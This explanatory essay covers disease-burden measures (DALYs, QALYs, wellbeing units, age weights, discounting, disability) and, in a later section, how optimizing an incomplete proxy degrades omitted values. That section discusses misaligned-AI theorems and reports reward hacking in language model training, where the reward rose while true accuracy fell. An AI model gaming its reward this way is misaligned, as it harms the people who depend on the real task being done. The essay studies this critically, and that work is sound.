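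Some economists would measure wellbeing directly. The British Treasury defines one wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, as a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The weight then comes from how people with a condition rate their own lives rather than from how others imagine living with it.

Basing the weights on life satisfaction would probably move mental illness up the ranking. In GBD 2010, mild depression has a weight of 0.159 and blindness 0.195, so preventing 1,000 years of mild depression averts 159 DALYs, while preventing 1,000 years of blindness averts 195. To illustrate how adaptation could matter, suppose that people in good health rate their lives at 7.5 on average, blind people at 6.5 and people with mild depression at 6.0. With these invented scores, preventing the blindness gains 1,000 WELLBYs and preventing the depression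 gains 1,500, which reverses the order.

Values based on imagined health can give mental illness too little weight, because people may underestimate how hard it is to get used to. When members of the British public valued health states for the three-level version of the EQ-5D, they took off 0.123 for moderate pain and 0.071 for moderate anxiety or depression. A unit based on self-ratings could instead overstate the effect of depression, which can make people rate everything in their lives more harshly.

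Depression had already gained weight relative to blindness between the 1996 panel and the 2010 surveys. The older system gave untreated depression and blindness the same weight, 0.60. GBD 2010 gives severe depression a weight of 0.655, more than three times that of blindness. This shift did not require a unit based on wellbeing, because the weight for blindness fell.

Wellbeing units also need a value for death, which a question about life satisfaction doesn't provide. If being dead counts as 0, losing a year of life at 7.5 is as bad as five years of mild depression in the example. If being dead counts as 2, because people who score below 2 tend to think their lives are not worth living, a lost year is as bad as about 3.7 years of mild depression. Researchers also have to assume that different people use the scale in the same way, and they need another source of data for young children and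 people with severe dementia, who may be unable to answer.

The choice of scale also affects how much the most severe suffering counts. A disability weight cannot exceed 1, so a year of the worst suffering can never count for more than a year lost to death. The British public valued the worst state on the EQ-5D at −0.594, where 0 is equivalent to being dead. Replacing a year in that state with a year in full health would gain almost 1.6 quality-adjusted life years but avert at most one DALY.

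### Whether "healthier" is only a description

In *Quantifying the burden of disease* (1994), Murray, the DALY's first designer, acknowledged that any such measure involves value judgments and discussed four "key social choices". According to a monograph from OHE (2002), a British health-economics institute, one of the DALY's founding principles was to include any health outcome that represents a loss of welfare. The weights were later changed to cover health alone, which makes them look more like measurements, as if respondents were only reporting how much health each person had.

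Someone who took part in the later stages of the 2010 work commented under *Disability Weights* that the new method was meant to avoid questions about the value of life and ask only about levels of health, where doctors can more plausibly claim expertise. The commenter considers the result worse overall and possibly incoherent. People choosing between programmes want to know how much each would improve lives, and for infertility and intellectual disability this can differ greatly from how healthy a person seems.

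Asking who is healthier can still require a value judgment. If one person cannot walk far and another cannot walk at all, respondents can compare how much each can do. But if one is blind and the other has constant neck pain, there is no common physical quantity to compare, so respondents have to decide how much sight matters relative to freedom from pain. The comparison with death also requires a value judgment, since nobody can observe how many cases of blindness equal one death.

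Moral attitudes may also have affected the answers. The descriptions of drug use disorders mentioned drugs, although the researchers deliberately left causes out of the other descriptions. Heroin and other opioid dependence received a weight of 0.641, higher than the 0.573 for kidney failure treated with dialysis. Salomon and colleagues suspect that disapproval of drug use raised some of these weights.

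There are reasonable grounds for measuring health separately. Salomon and colleagues point out that 135 national constitutions contain provisions on health, and that public policy often gives it a special status. A planner can also add other losses, such as lost income or childlessness, in separate columns, though these help only if someone fills them in and the decision takes account of them. But giving health a special status is a value-based reason for the design, which makes the measure value-laden by Schroeder's definition.

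## How age, time and existing disability change the total

Severity weights set how much a year of illness counts. Until its 2010 edition, the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) also adjusted each lost year for the age at which the person would have lived it and for how far in the future it lay. The age weight was:

weight of a year lived at age *x* = 0.1658 × *x* × e^(−0.04*x*)

Here e is about 2.718. The weight is 0 at birth, peaks at 1.52 at age 25 and falls to 0.54 by age 80. It peaks at 25 because a function of this form is highest at 1 ÷ 0.04. The other constant, 0.1658, keeps the world's total the same as it would be without age weights. A decade of life counts as 13.4 years between ages 10 and 20, 10.1 years between 50 and 60, and 6.2 years between 70 and 80.

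The second adjustment was a 3% discount rate, which multiplies a year lost *t* years from now by e^(−0.03*t*). A year lost 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year lost today. For a death that takes 80 years of life, the discounted years add up to:

(1 − e^(−0.03 × 80)) ÷ 0.03 = 30.3

Discounting alone reduces 80 lost years to about 30, and 40 lost years to 23.3. A death 80 years early therefore counts only 1.3 times as much as a death 40 years early, which lowers the relative importance of children's deaths.

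*Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors* (Lopez, Mathers, Ezzati and colleagues, 2006) reports the world's disease burden for 2001 with and without discounting and age weights. Discounting raised the share due to non-fatal illness from just over a quarter to at least 36%, because it shrinks the long losses from early death. Adding age weights to the discounted figures cut the share borne by people over 60 in low- and middle-income countries from 21% to 13%. Older people's share was similar with both adjustments and with neither.

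### Murray's reasons and the critics' replies

Murray chose the age function to reflect how much the young and the elderly depend on other adults. People between 20 and 50 are more likely to look after small children or ageing parents, so their illness also affects others. According to OHE, he settled on 0.04 after consulting public health experts and informally polling an advisory board.

Murray's main reason for discounting was to avoid excessive sacrifice by people alive now. Suppose that eradicating a disease would save 1,000 healthy years every year, for ever. Without discounting, the benefit is infinite, so eradication ranks above any treatment for people who are ill today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the benefit is 1,000 ÷ 0.03, or about 33,000 years, which other programmes could match or exceed. Murray thought 3% was about the lowest rate that economists would accept and the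 highest that public health practitioners would.

Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found the implications of both adjustments unacceptable. They held that a year of life has the same value at any age, and asked why social roles should justify weighting by age but not by occupation or tax bracket. Murray and Acharya answered that everyone can expect to pass through every age, so age weights need not favour one group over another. That answer is weaker for a child with a fatal illness, whose years of sickness get low weights and who will not live to 25.

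Anand and Hanson also doubted the evidence for the age weights. Some of it came from asking managers of tuberculosis programmes how they valued preventing deaths at different ages. The managers may have been thinking of earnings, or of the poor health of old age, which the disability weights already count.

On discounting, they argued that the same illness should not count for less just because it happens later, and that discounting future lives can excuse environmental damage. They did not think Murray's discomfort with the eradication example justified a discount rate. OHE points out that they relied on intuition too. The example shows that some limit on sacrifice is needed, but a planner could set that limit directly by reserving part of the budget for people alive now. Murray considered this and thought any division would be arbitrary.

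The GBD dropped age weighting and time discounting in its 2010 edition, when Murray's team redefined the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) as a measure only of population health. In *The Construction of the DALY*, Anand and Reddy (2019) say they believe the earlier criticism prompted the change. Schroeder notes that equal age weights are value-free if the team only wanted to count lost health, but value-laden if it chose them because it believed health matters equally at every age. The team mentioned both ideas in its explanation, though Schroeder thinks counting lost health was the main one.

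These adjustments seldom changed the overall ranking of diseases much. Lopez and colleagues found no large changes, because diseases differ so much in how many people they affect. But the order of two particular conditions can still reverse. Arnesen and Kapiriri (2004), in *Can the value choices in DALYs influence global priority-setting?*, compared major depression with developmental disability caused by malnutrition. With different value choices, malnutrition's share of the two conditions' combined burden rose from 14% to 90%. They changed the disability weights as well as the age weights and discount rate, so age and time explain only part of the reversal.

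### Why economists still discount health

Many analysts who compare the costs and benefits of treatments still discount future health. Turner and colleagues report that national guidelines usually recommend a rate between 1.5% and 5%, while 3% is common in global health. Studies that only measure the burden of disease have moved closer to the GBD's approach. *Burden of infectious disease studies in Europe and the United Kingdom* found that 77% of the studies it reviewed used neither age weights nor discounting, and 17% used at least one of them.

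One argument for discounting health is that analysts already discount costs. Suppose a health ministry can run a programme that costs $1 million and averts 1,000 DALYs, or $1,000 per DALY. If the ministry waits ten years, a 3% annual discount rate reduces the cost to about $744,000 in today's terms. If health is not discounted, the cost per DALY falls to about $744, and waiting another ten years lowers it further. Discounting both at the same rate keeps the cost per DALY at $1,000 whenever the programme starts.

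Some economists reply that this paradox has little practical importance, and others defend a lower rate for health on ethical grounds. Since 2021, the World Health Organization's guide to cost-effectiveness analysis has recommended discounting costs at 3% and reporting results twice, with health discounted at 0% and at 3%, instead of choosing one rate for health.

### How long people should have lived

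The number of years lost to each death also depends on the life expectancy analysts assume. The 1990 GBD used a life expectancy at birth of 82.5 years for women, the level Japanese women had reached, and 80 for men. The 2010 edition used 86.0 years for both sexes.

The DALY uses a single standard for life expectancy so that a death in a poor country doesn't count less than the same death in a rich one. In *Which Values Should Be Built Into Economic Measures?*, Schroeder explains that the DALY therefore measures how many more years people should have lived, which can differ greatly from how many more they would have lived.

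The difference between local and standard life expectancy can change which programme a ministry chooses. In an invented country, a vaccine would save ten five-year-olds, and a heart programme would save thirty people aged 60. Local life expectancy gives each child 61 more years and each older patient 17, while the standard table gives them 82 and 29.

| Programme | Years saved, standard table | Years saved, local table |
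|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 10 × 82 = 820 | 10 × 61 = 610 |
| Heart programme | 30 × 29 = 870 | 30 × 17 = 510 |

The heart programme ranks first with the standard table and second with the local one, because the standard table multiplies the older patients' expected years by 1.7 but the children's by only 1.3. The health economist Alan Williams found that this side effect could give older people in richer countries more weight than young adults in poorer ones.

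Anand and Reddy think a standard life table is suitable for comparing disease burdens across countries, perhaps to decide how much aid each should get, and a local table is better for choosing programmes within one country. A health ministry that receives only the standard totals cannot easily switch to a local table. Schroeder argues that it would need deaths broken down by age, sex and place, and life expectancy for each group. The ministry can estimate the effect of age weights more easily, if it knows roughly how old a disease's victims are. Schroeder concludes that the makers of a measure have more reason to build in a value when users would struggle to add it themselves.

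Using one life expectancy table for both sexes is more controversial. Murray's team argued that the gap between men's and women's life expectancy was narrowing and that society had no reason to aim lower for men. Anand and Reddy answered that women live longer partly for biological reasons, so a woman who dies at 50 loses more years than a man who dies at the same age, and a shared table understates women's burden. In Japan, women's life expectancy was still six years longer than men's in 2016. A shared table is easier to defend as a goal for everyone than as an estimate of the years each person lost.

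The earlier separate life tables for men and women made little difference in practice. Lopez and colleagues show that age weights and discounting together shrank the gap between the sexes in years lost to a death at birth from 2.5 to 0.1.

### Less noticed choices

Schroeder identifies at least eight value choices in versions of the DALY and argues that most discussions miss several of them. One is how to weight two conditions in the same person. The GBD now reduces both weights, but in the 1990 study Murray counted them in full when the conditions occurred together by chance. He thought it unfair for blindness to count less in a population where many people already had other disabilities. He accepted that adding the weights could bring someone's total above 1, which would rate them as worse off than dead.

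Another choice is how to group causes. The 2010 GBD divided cancers by the part of the body where they began, and the highest-ranked, lung cancer, came 22nd. If the team had treated all cancers as one cause, cancer would have ranked first. A minister who reads only the top ten would then have seen cancer on the list, even though the number of people with cancer would be the same.

### The disability dilemma

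If a year with a disability has a quality weight, *q*, below 1, extending a disabled person's life produces fewer quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) than extending a healthy person's life by the same amount. For ten years, the possible gains are:

keeping a disabled person alive = 10 × *q*

curing a disabled person who would live anyway = 10 × (1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.6, keeping the disabled person alive gains 6 QALYs, compared with 10 for a healthy person. A service that maximises QALYs will save the healthy person if it can save only one. Raising *q* to 1 makes the two lives count equally, but then curing the disability gains nothing. The QALYs gained by keeping the disabled person alive and those gained by the cure always add up to 10, so raising one lowers the other.

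The philosopher John Harris made the best-known version of the objection in his 1987 paper "QALYfying the Value of Life". He accepted that most people would choose a healthy year over a year of illness for themselves. But he denied that this makes a healthy person's life more worth saving than a sick person's, since both may want to go on living just as much. He argued that QALYs put disabled people in double jeopardy, because they have the disability and then get lower priority for life-saving treatment because of it. He wanted health services to count people's lives equally, regardless of how many years they had left or how healthy those years would be.

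Health economists reply that QALYs measure the benefit of treatment, not the worth of the patient, and that a QALY counts the same whoever gains it. A health service that counted only lives saved would also have no way to value a hip replacement or pain relief. That is a strong reason to measure quality of life, but it doesn't justify using the same measure to choose whose life to save.

In 1995, the philosopher Peter Singer and three colleagues defended QALYs against the charge of double jeopardy. They argued that people who did not know whether they would be disabled would want the system that gave them the best prospect of a long and healthy life, which means giving priority to the years with the highest quality. This argument depends on accurate quality weights. If members of the public set the weights and overestimate how bad a disability is, the system will give up years that disabled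 people value more highly than the public does.

Health services often choose treatments for a whole group of patients, which limits the problem. If a service funds a pneumonia drug for everyone, a patient in a wheelchair gets it too. The problem is worst when most patients in the group have a disability, as with a drug that prolongs the lives of people with a muscle-wasting disease, or when doctors must choose between individuals.

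### Measuring a burden and valuing a life saved

The DALY seems to avoid the problem because it counts each year lost to death as a full year. Anand and Reddy give the example of a man in a wheelchair, with a disability weight of 0.5, who dies of tuberculosis at 40. Without tuberculosis, he would still have been in the wheelchair, but the DALY counts his lost years as if he would have spent them in perfect health.

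A man's existing disability doesn't change the DALYs counted for his death, but it reduces the calculated benefit of saving him. Suppose he had 40 years left, so his death adds 40 DALYs to the burden. An analyst who counts only the death prevented will report a benefit of 40 DALYs. But if treatment saves him, he lives those years with a disability weighted at 0.5, which adds 40 × 0.5 = 20 DALYs. Subtracting these leaves a benefit of 20 DALYs, half the benefit of saving someone without a disability who had the same number of years left.

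Anand and Hanson criticised the DALY's supporters for treating measuring burden and allocating resources as one exercise, when each needs different information. When a health service chooses the option that lowers the total burden most, it is using that total to judge whose life to save.

Campbell (2025), in *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions*, gives another case in which a lower burden is a poor guide. Suppose treating one couple's infertility averts 5 DALYs for them. In a country where people live to 80 on average, their child can be expected to fall 6.6 years short of the GBD's ideal of 86.6. If that shortfall counts, the treatment adds a net 1.6 DALYs to the world's burden, although nobody is worse off.

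### What institutions did

In the United States, similar objections contributed to the federal government's decision in 1992 to reject Oregon's plan for rationing health care (described in a later section). The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover or how much to pay. The act placed a similar restriction on a research institute it created. The restrictions also apply to other measures that discount the value of a life because of disability.

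The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 prohibits Medicare's drug price negotiators from using research in a way that values extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person less than extending someone else's. Congress had not repealed this restriction by mid-2025. In 2024, the health department issued a rule that prohibits organisations it funds from denying or limiting care by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability. A broader bill to ban quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) across federal health programmes passed the House of Representatives that year but did not become law.

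These rules restrict certain decisions, but researchers can still calculate QALYs. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, reports QALYs alongside a second measure, the equal value of life years gained. This measure gives every added year of life the same weight, 0.851, whatever the patient's disability. It counts improvements in quality of life only during the years the patient would have lived without the treatment.

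If one drug adds ten years at a quality of 0.5 and another adds ten years at 0.8, they gain 5 and 8 QALYs, but each scores 8.51 on the second measure. Under that measure, patients with a lasting disability are no longer at a disadvantage when a drug extends their lives, but a drug company gets no credit for making the added years healthier. Reporting both measures lets an insurer see that difference, though it still has to decide which to follow.

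NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, kept the QALY but introduced a severity modifier in 2022. To apply it, NICE compares the future QALYs that patients can expect under current care with those of people of the same age and sex without the condition. If patients are expected to lose at least 12 QALYs, or 85% of the total they would have without the condition, NICE multiplies the QALY gain from a new treatment by 1.2. If they are expected to lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%, the multiplier is 1.7.

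Suppose patients can expect 2 QALYs with a disease and would have 15 without it. They lose 13 QALYs, or 87%, so a drug that gains one QALY counts as gaining 1.2. The modifier can help disabled patients if their condition is severe enough, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma. NICE multiplies the value of a cure and the value of a longer life by the same number, so for patients with the same disease, a year with a disability still counts for less than a year in full health.

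Discounting also affects who qualifies for the severity modifier. NICE discounts future QALYs at 3.5% a year when it measures severity. If a child will lose 20 healthy years to a disease, starting 50 years from now, the discounted loss is about 2.6 QALYs, too few to qualify. If the loss started today, it would be 14.7 QALYs, which is enough.

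## What optimization does to a harm that is left out or underweighted

When a total leaves out a harm, nobody gets credit for reducing it. Optimizing that total can also make the harm grow, because protecting people from it takes money, time or attention that would improve the total if spent elsewhere. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this process mathematically and proves when it must happen.

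### The model

The model describes the world by a list of attributes that people value. More of each attribute is better, so a harm appears as its opposite, such as freedom from polio or from fear. Each attribute has a lower bound, the worst it can get. The rest of the model has three parts:

- True utility, which rises with every attribute.
- A shared resource limit. More of any attribute uses up more of the same resource, so gains in one eventually require losses in another.
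- A proxy, which rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others.

An optimizer changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go. It may take any route, and true utility affects the route only through the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement alone. All four goals draw on the same users' attention and screen space.

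### Why omitted attributes fall to their lower bound

The first theorem applies to any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound.

The proof is by contradiction. If some omitted attribute were still above its lower bound in the final state, lowering it slightly would free some of the shared resource without changing the proxy, which ignores that attribute. Using the freed resource to increase an attribute that the proxy includes would then raise the proxy. The proxy was therefore not at its maximum, so the state was not final.

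In the proof, the omitted attribute falls only because it was using resources, so the optimizer doesn't need to gain from the harm itself. The theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad, since that depends on how much the omitted attributes matter.

### Four attributes and one budget

Suppose the four attributes of the recommender system are equally valuable, so true utility is their sum. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.78 each. The optimizer raises revenue and engagement equally, taking the resources equally from diversity and well-being.

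| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 4.00 | 5.83 | 8.0 | 19.7 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 2.00 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the true total rises to 20 and then falls to 14.1. Because the budget counts squares, raising an attribute uses more of the budget the higher that attribute already is. At the start, giving up a little diversity adds about 3.4 times as much revenue, which increases the true total. When both are at 5, a small loss of diversity adds an equal amount of revenue. When revenue has reached 7 and diversity has fallen to 1, a small gain in revenue requires giving up about seven times as much diversity.

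Most of the damage comes at the end, when diversity and well-being lose their remaining 4 units as the proxy makes its last gain of about 0.6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the true total eventually fell below its starting level no matter which two of the four attributes they put in the proxy.

### When the loss has no limit

The second theorem covers worlds in which an omitted attribute can fall very far. Its condition concerns the set of states that respect the resource limit, ignoring the lower bounds, and have a true utility of at least *u*. This set must be compact for every *u*, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction either breaks the resource limit or brings true utility below *u*.

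The condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy has the following property. For any level of utility, however low, and any attribute the proxy omits, optimizing the proxy will eventually bring true utility down to that level or below if the attribute's lower bound is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition can arise from diminishing returns, when each further gain in an attribute adds less utility per unit of resources.

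An example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows why the lower bound on an omitted value matters. People value happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, equally, but the proxy includes only happiness. The resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. If beauty cannot fall below 0, optimizing the proxy leaves beauty at 0 and happiness at about 4.25, for a total of about 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises by less than 0.1, to about 4.32, and the total falls to about −5.7.

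Neth has two objections to using compactness to explain why proxies fail. The first is that it doesn't guarantee harm. In the version where beauty stops at 0, the condition holds, but a world that starts with 2 units of each attribute improves from a total of 4 to 4.25. The second is that the condition fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although optimizing a proxy can still do harm then.

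The second objection matters for most of the harms in health and war statistics. The number of people with a disorder cannot exceed the population, so a theorem about unlimited losses describes these harms poorly. The first theorem is more useful because it requires only some lower bound, whatever its value.

### Neth's two conditions

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions about what happens when omitted attributes reach their lower bounds. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. By the first theorem, the proxy's final state then cannot have the highest true utility. In the recommender example, the best state has all four attributes at 5, for a true utility of 20. Optimizing the proxy yields only 14.14, a shortfall of 5.86 that Neth calls the ideal proxy loss. Finding and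 maximizing the true utility is worthwhile if doing so would use up less utility than that.

Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, under which optimizing the proxy must leave the world worse than it is today, not merely short of the best possible one. The condition holds if some omitted attribute is above its lower bound today and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than today's. The recommender example meets it narrowly. With diversity at zero, the highest possible total is 17.3, reached by setting the other three attributes at 5.77 each, which is just under the starting total of 17.56. Optimizing the proxy lowers the total to 14.14, an actual proxy loss of 3.42.

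Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. A starting total of 17 would fail the condition, but the optimizer would still lower it to 14.1. The condition is most useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the starting point. If all four attributes had started at 3, with most of the budget unused, the total would have risen from 12 to 14.1. Optimizing an incomplete measure can therefore improve a wasteful or neglected system and damage a well-run one.

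Some omissions do no harm even in the long run. Neth gives an example in which two attributes require equal resources, but one is worth twice as much as the other. Optimizing a proxy that includes only the more valuable attribute puts all the resources into it, which also maximizes true utility.

### A harm with too small a weight

Suppose the designers of the recommender system include all four attributes but give diversity and well-being a weight of only 0.2. Because the budget limits the sum of the attributes' squares, the optimizer sets each attribute in proportion to its weight, so revenue and engagement end at 6.93 each and diversity and well-being at 1.39 each. The true total is 16.6, which is better than leaving the two attributes out but worse than the 17.6 at the start.

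A smaller error does much less damage. The result is better than the start for any weight above about 0.3. A weight of 0.5 gives a total of 19.0, and a weight of 0.9 gives 19.97, almost the maximum.

A small difference in weight matters much more when the cost of preventing each case doesn't rise with spending. Suppose an agency has $100 million to spend on two harms, and every $1 million prevents 1,000 cases of either one. The objective gives the first harm a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.9. Spending everything on the first scores 100,000, an even split scores 95,000, and spending everything on the second scores 90,000. The optimizer therefore spends nothing on the second harm, just as it would if the objective had left that harm out.

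People lose nothing from this if they consider the two kinds of case equally bad and care only about the number prevented, because the agency prevents 100,000 cases either way. They do lose if the first few million spent on each harm matter most, perhaps because that money reaches the worst cases. If the value of spending on a harm is the square root of the millions spent, an even split is worth 2 × √50 = 14.1 and putting everything into one harm is worth √100 = 10, so a 10% error in the weight reduces the value by 29%.

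Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy can include every attribute and still lead to a bad state if it trades the attributes off at the wrong rates. A state is efficient if no attribute can be raised without lowering another. For every efficient state, however bad, some proxy that rises with every attribute leads a strong enough optimizer there. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely.

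In the recommender example, the worst efficient state puts one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero. Optimizing a proxy that gives one attribute a weight of 1 and the other three 0.01 produces a state close to this, with a true total of about 10.3. That is worse than leaving two attributes out, so including every harm in an objective gives little protection if the weights are bad enough. Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, not that designers are likely to choose one. They also note that the result depends heavily on which combinations of attributes are possible.

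### Paying people for what can be measured

Economists had already found a similar problem in how employers pay staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. They discuss a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and spoken communication in favour of the basic skills tested. Factory workers whose pay depends on output may let quality slip or neglect their machines.

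Their clearest result concerns a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes, such as courtesy and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some care. The builder has no preference between tasks and will happily do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, however small, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends no time on care. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though the owner values speed and can measure it.

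This is the same all-or-nothing outcome as in the agency's budget, and it has the same cause: effort moves freely between the two tasks. When effort doesn't move so freely, some reward can be worthwhile. If the measure is accurate, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward simplifies to:

best reward = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and *d* is how much unmeasured effort falls for each extra unit of measured effort. If both tasks are worth 1 and *d* is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5. If the tasks help each other, *d* is negative. At −0.5, the best reward is 1.5, more than the measured task is worth by itself, because rewarding it also raises effort on the other.

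*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this theory to AI training. The paper assumes that a model's behaviour depends partly on the reward it is trained on and partly on how far it has adopted its designers' wider aims. An unmeasured quality then keeps some weight, but less than it deserves. If the two influences are equally strong and the reward values the measured qualities correctly, the omitted qualities have an effective weight of 0.5. In the recommender example, this gives a total of 19.0 instead of 14.1.

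Wang and Huang conclude that neglect of unmeasured qualities is a structural result of training, not a correctable bug. Their proof compares the outcome with the best possible use of effort, so it shows a loss of Neth's first kind. It doesn't show that training leaves people worse off than before. In the example, the resulting total of 19.0 is below the maximum of 20 but above the starting total of 17.6.

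### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general warning about such measures. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Besides competition for resources, this can happen when a search through many options favours those that the measure gets most wrong. Suppose health programmes have true benefits spread evenly between 0 and 10. Their scores are accurate, except that one programme in 1,000 gets between 100 and 1,000 extra points by mistake. An official who picks the highest score out of ten will almost always get a good programme, with an average benefit of about 9. An official who picks the highest out of 10,000 will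 almost certainly get one of the wrongly scored programmes, with an average benefit of about 5, no better than choosing at random. If the mistakes are most common among harmful programmes, the wider search will do worse than chance.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extreme. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form, in which the measure becomes less informative at the top of the scale but the goal still reaches its maximum.

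If an objective's only error is that it leaves out a harm, the gap between the measure and the goal is that harm. The outcome then depends on whether any of the highest-scoring options cause the harm on an extreme scale. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know this in advance for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal. The paper treats the strong form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default and calls for a limit on optimization. It is right that nobody can know in advance, but its choice of default is a judgment, because the proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions.

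Optimizing an imperfect measure can make the true result rise and then fall, but it doesn't always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the case of a score that is too high by the same amount for every option. This score still ranks the options correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. Other errors can make the true result fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

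### When the argument weakens

The first theorem assumes that the optimizer can free resources by letting an omitted harm get worse. It can't always do this if the measured and unmeasured harms have the same cause. A city that measures only deaths from diarrhoea may clean its water supply, which also prevents illnesses that it doesn't count. The vaccine against group B streptococcus prevents stillbirths even if the ministry that buys it counts only disease in infants.

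Harms that have risen and fallen together may stop doing so once someone optimizes for one of them. If the city finds that treating dehydration prevents deaths more cheaply than cleaning the water, deaths will fall while infections continue. Wang and Huang argue that a link between measured and unmeasured qualities weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it unless the link is perfect.

The argument also weakens if the two harms don't compete for resources. A commander who delays a strike until morning to lower the casualty estimate uses no resources that would have protected residents from terror. Separate budgets can also prevent competition, although one programme may still harm another's patients directly. Competition also ends if the measured harm disappears. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that increasing a measured attribute can always raise the proxy's value, but a count of cases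 cannot fall below zero. Once no cases remain, the optimizer has no reason to take more resources from anything else.

Finally, optimization may stop early. In the recommender example, the true total stays above its starting level until the proxy has made about 94% of its possible gain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion for AI systems with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable system tends to cause a catastrophe, but limiting its capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because the proxy keeps rising after the true total has turned. (A later section covers the remedies that follow from these models.)

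Language model training provides examples of both an early rise and an immediate fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a checklist to score its answers. An independent score rose with the checklist score to a peak of 31.2% around step 240 of 600, then fell to about 28% while the checklist score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the independent score dropped 22 points from its peak. Stopping early would have helped in both cases, but much more on the science questions.

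It would have helped less in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which describes a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the model's training reward rose while its accuracy on a separate set of questions fell from 50% to 33%.

### How to tell which case holds

A correlation between the measure and the goal before optimization is weak evidence that the measure is safe to optimize. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the correlation describes past outcomes, while an optimizer may choose options that were rare or absent among them. The better test is to measure the omitted harm in a sample of the options the optimizer selects.

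Officials running a health programme could randomly assign districts a strong or weak target and survey the omitted harm in both groups. If that harm falls furthest where the target is strong, the two harms tend to fall together. If it is the same everywhere, they probably don't compete, or the changes cancel out. If it rises where the target is strong, the programme is diverting resources or doing damage directly, and the size of the rise gives an estimate of *d* in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula. Neth warns that a disaster or some other outside event may be the real cause of a decline, and random assignment guards against this. Delayed harms would need a longer study.

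Developers can repeat an independent test throughout AI training. *Better Call Reward* tracks the correlation between the training reward and true accuracy, and that correlation stayed near zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat this kind of correlation as only a first check, because the goal can keep improving while the correlation fades. Developers therefore need to track the goal itself.

Measuring even one omitted attribute can give an earlier warning than measuring the total. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being fall from the first step, while the total doesn't fall until the proxy has passed 10. An early fall shows that the attributes compete, but it doesn't prove that the optimizer is doing harm, since those first trades were worth making. Someone can then decide how much more of the omitted attribute to give up. These tests all require a person to have named the omitted harm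 and found a way to detect it, so they can't reveal a harm that nobody has thought of.

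## What happened when medical priorities were set by formula

In 1987, Oregon's legislature moved money from organ transplants to prenatal care within Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. After a public debate about that choice, the state planned to extend Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line while covering fewer treatments. A commission of five doctors, four consumers, a nurse and a social worker would rank treatments by importance, and the legislature would fund the list from the top until the money ran out.

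The commission first tried to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduces a 1992 evaluation by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which gives the formula behind the preliminary list of May 1990:

priority score = *C* ÷ (*NB* × *D*)

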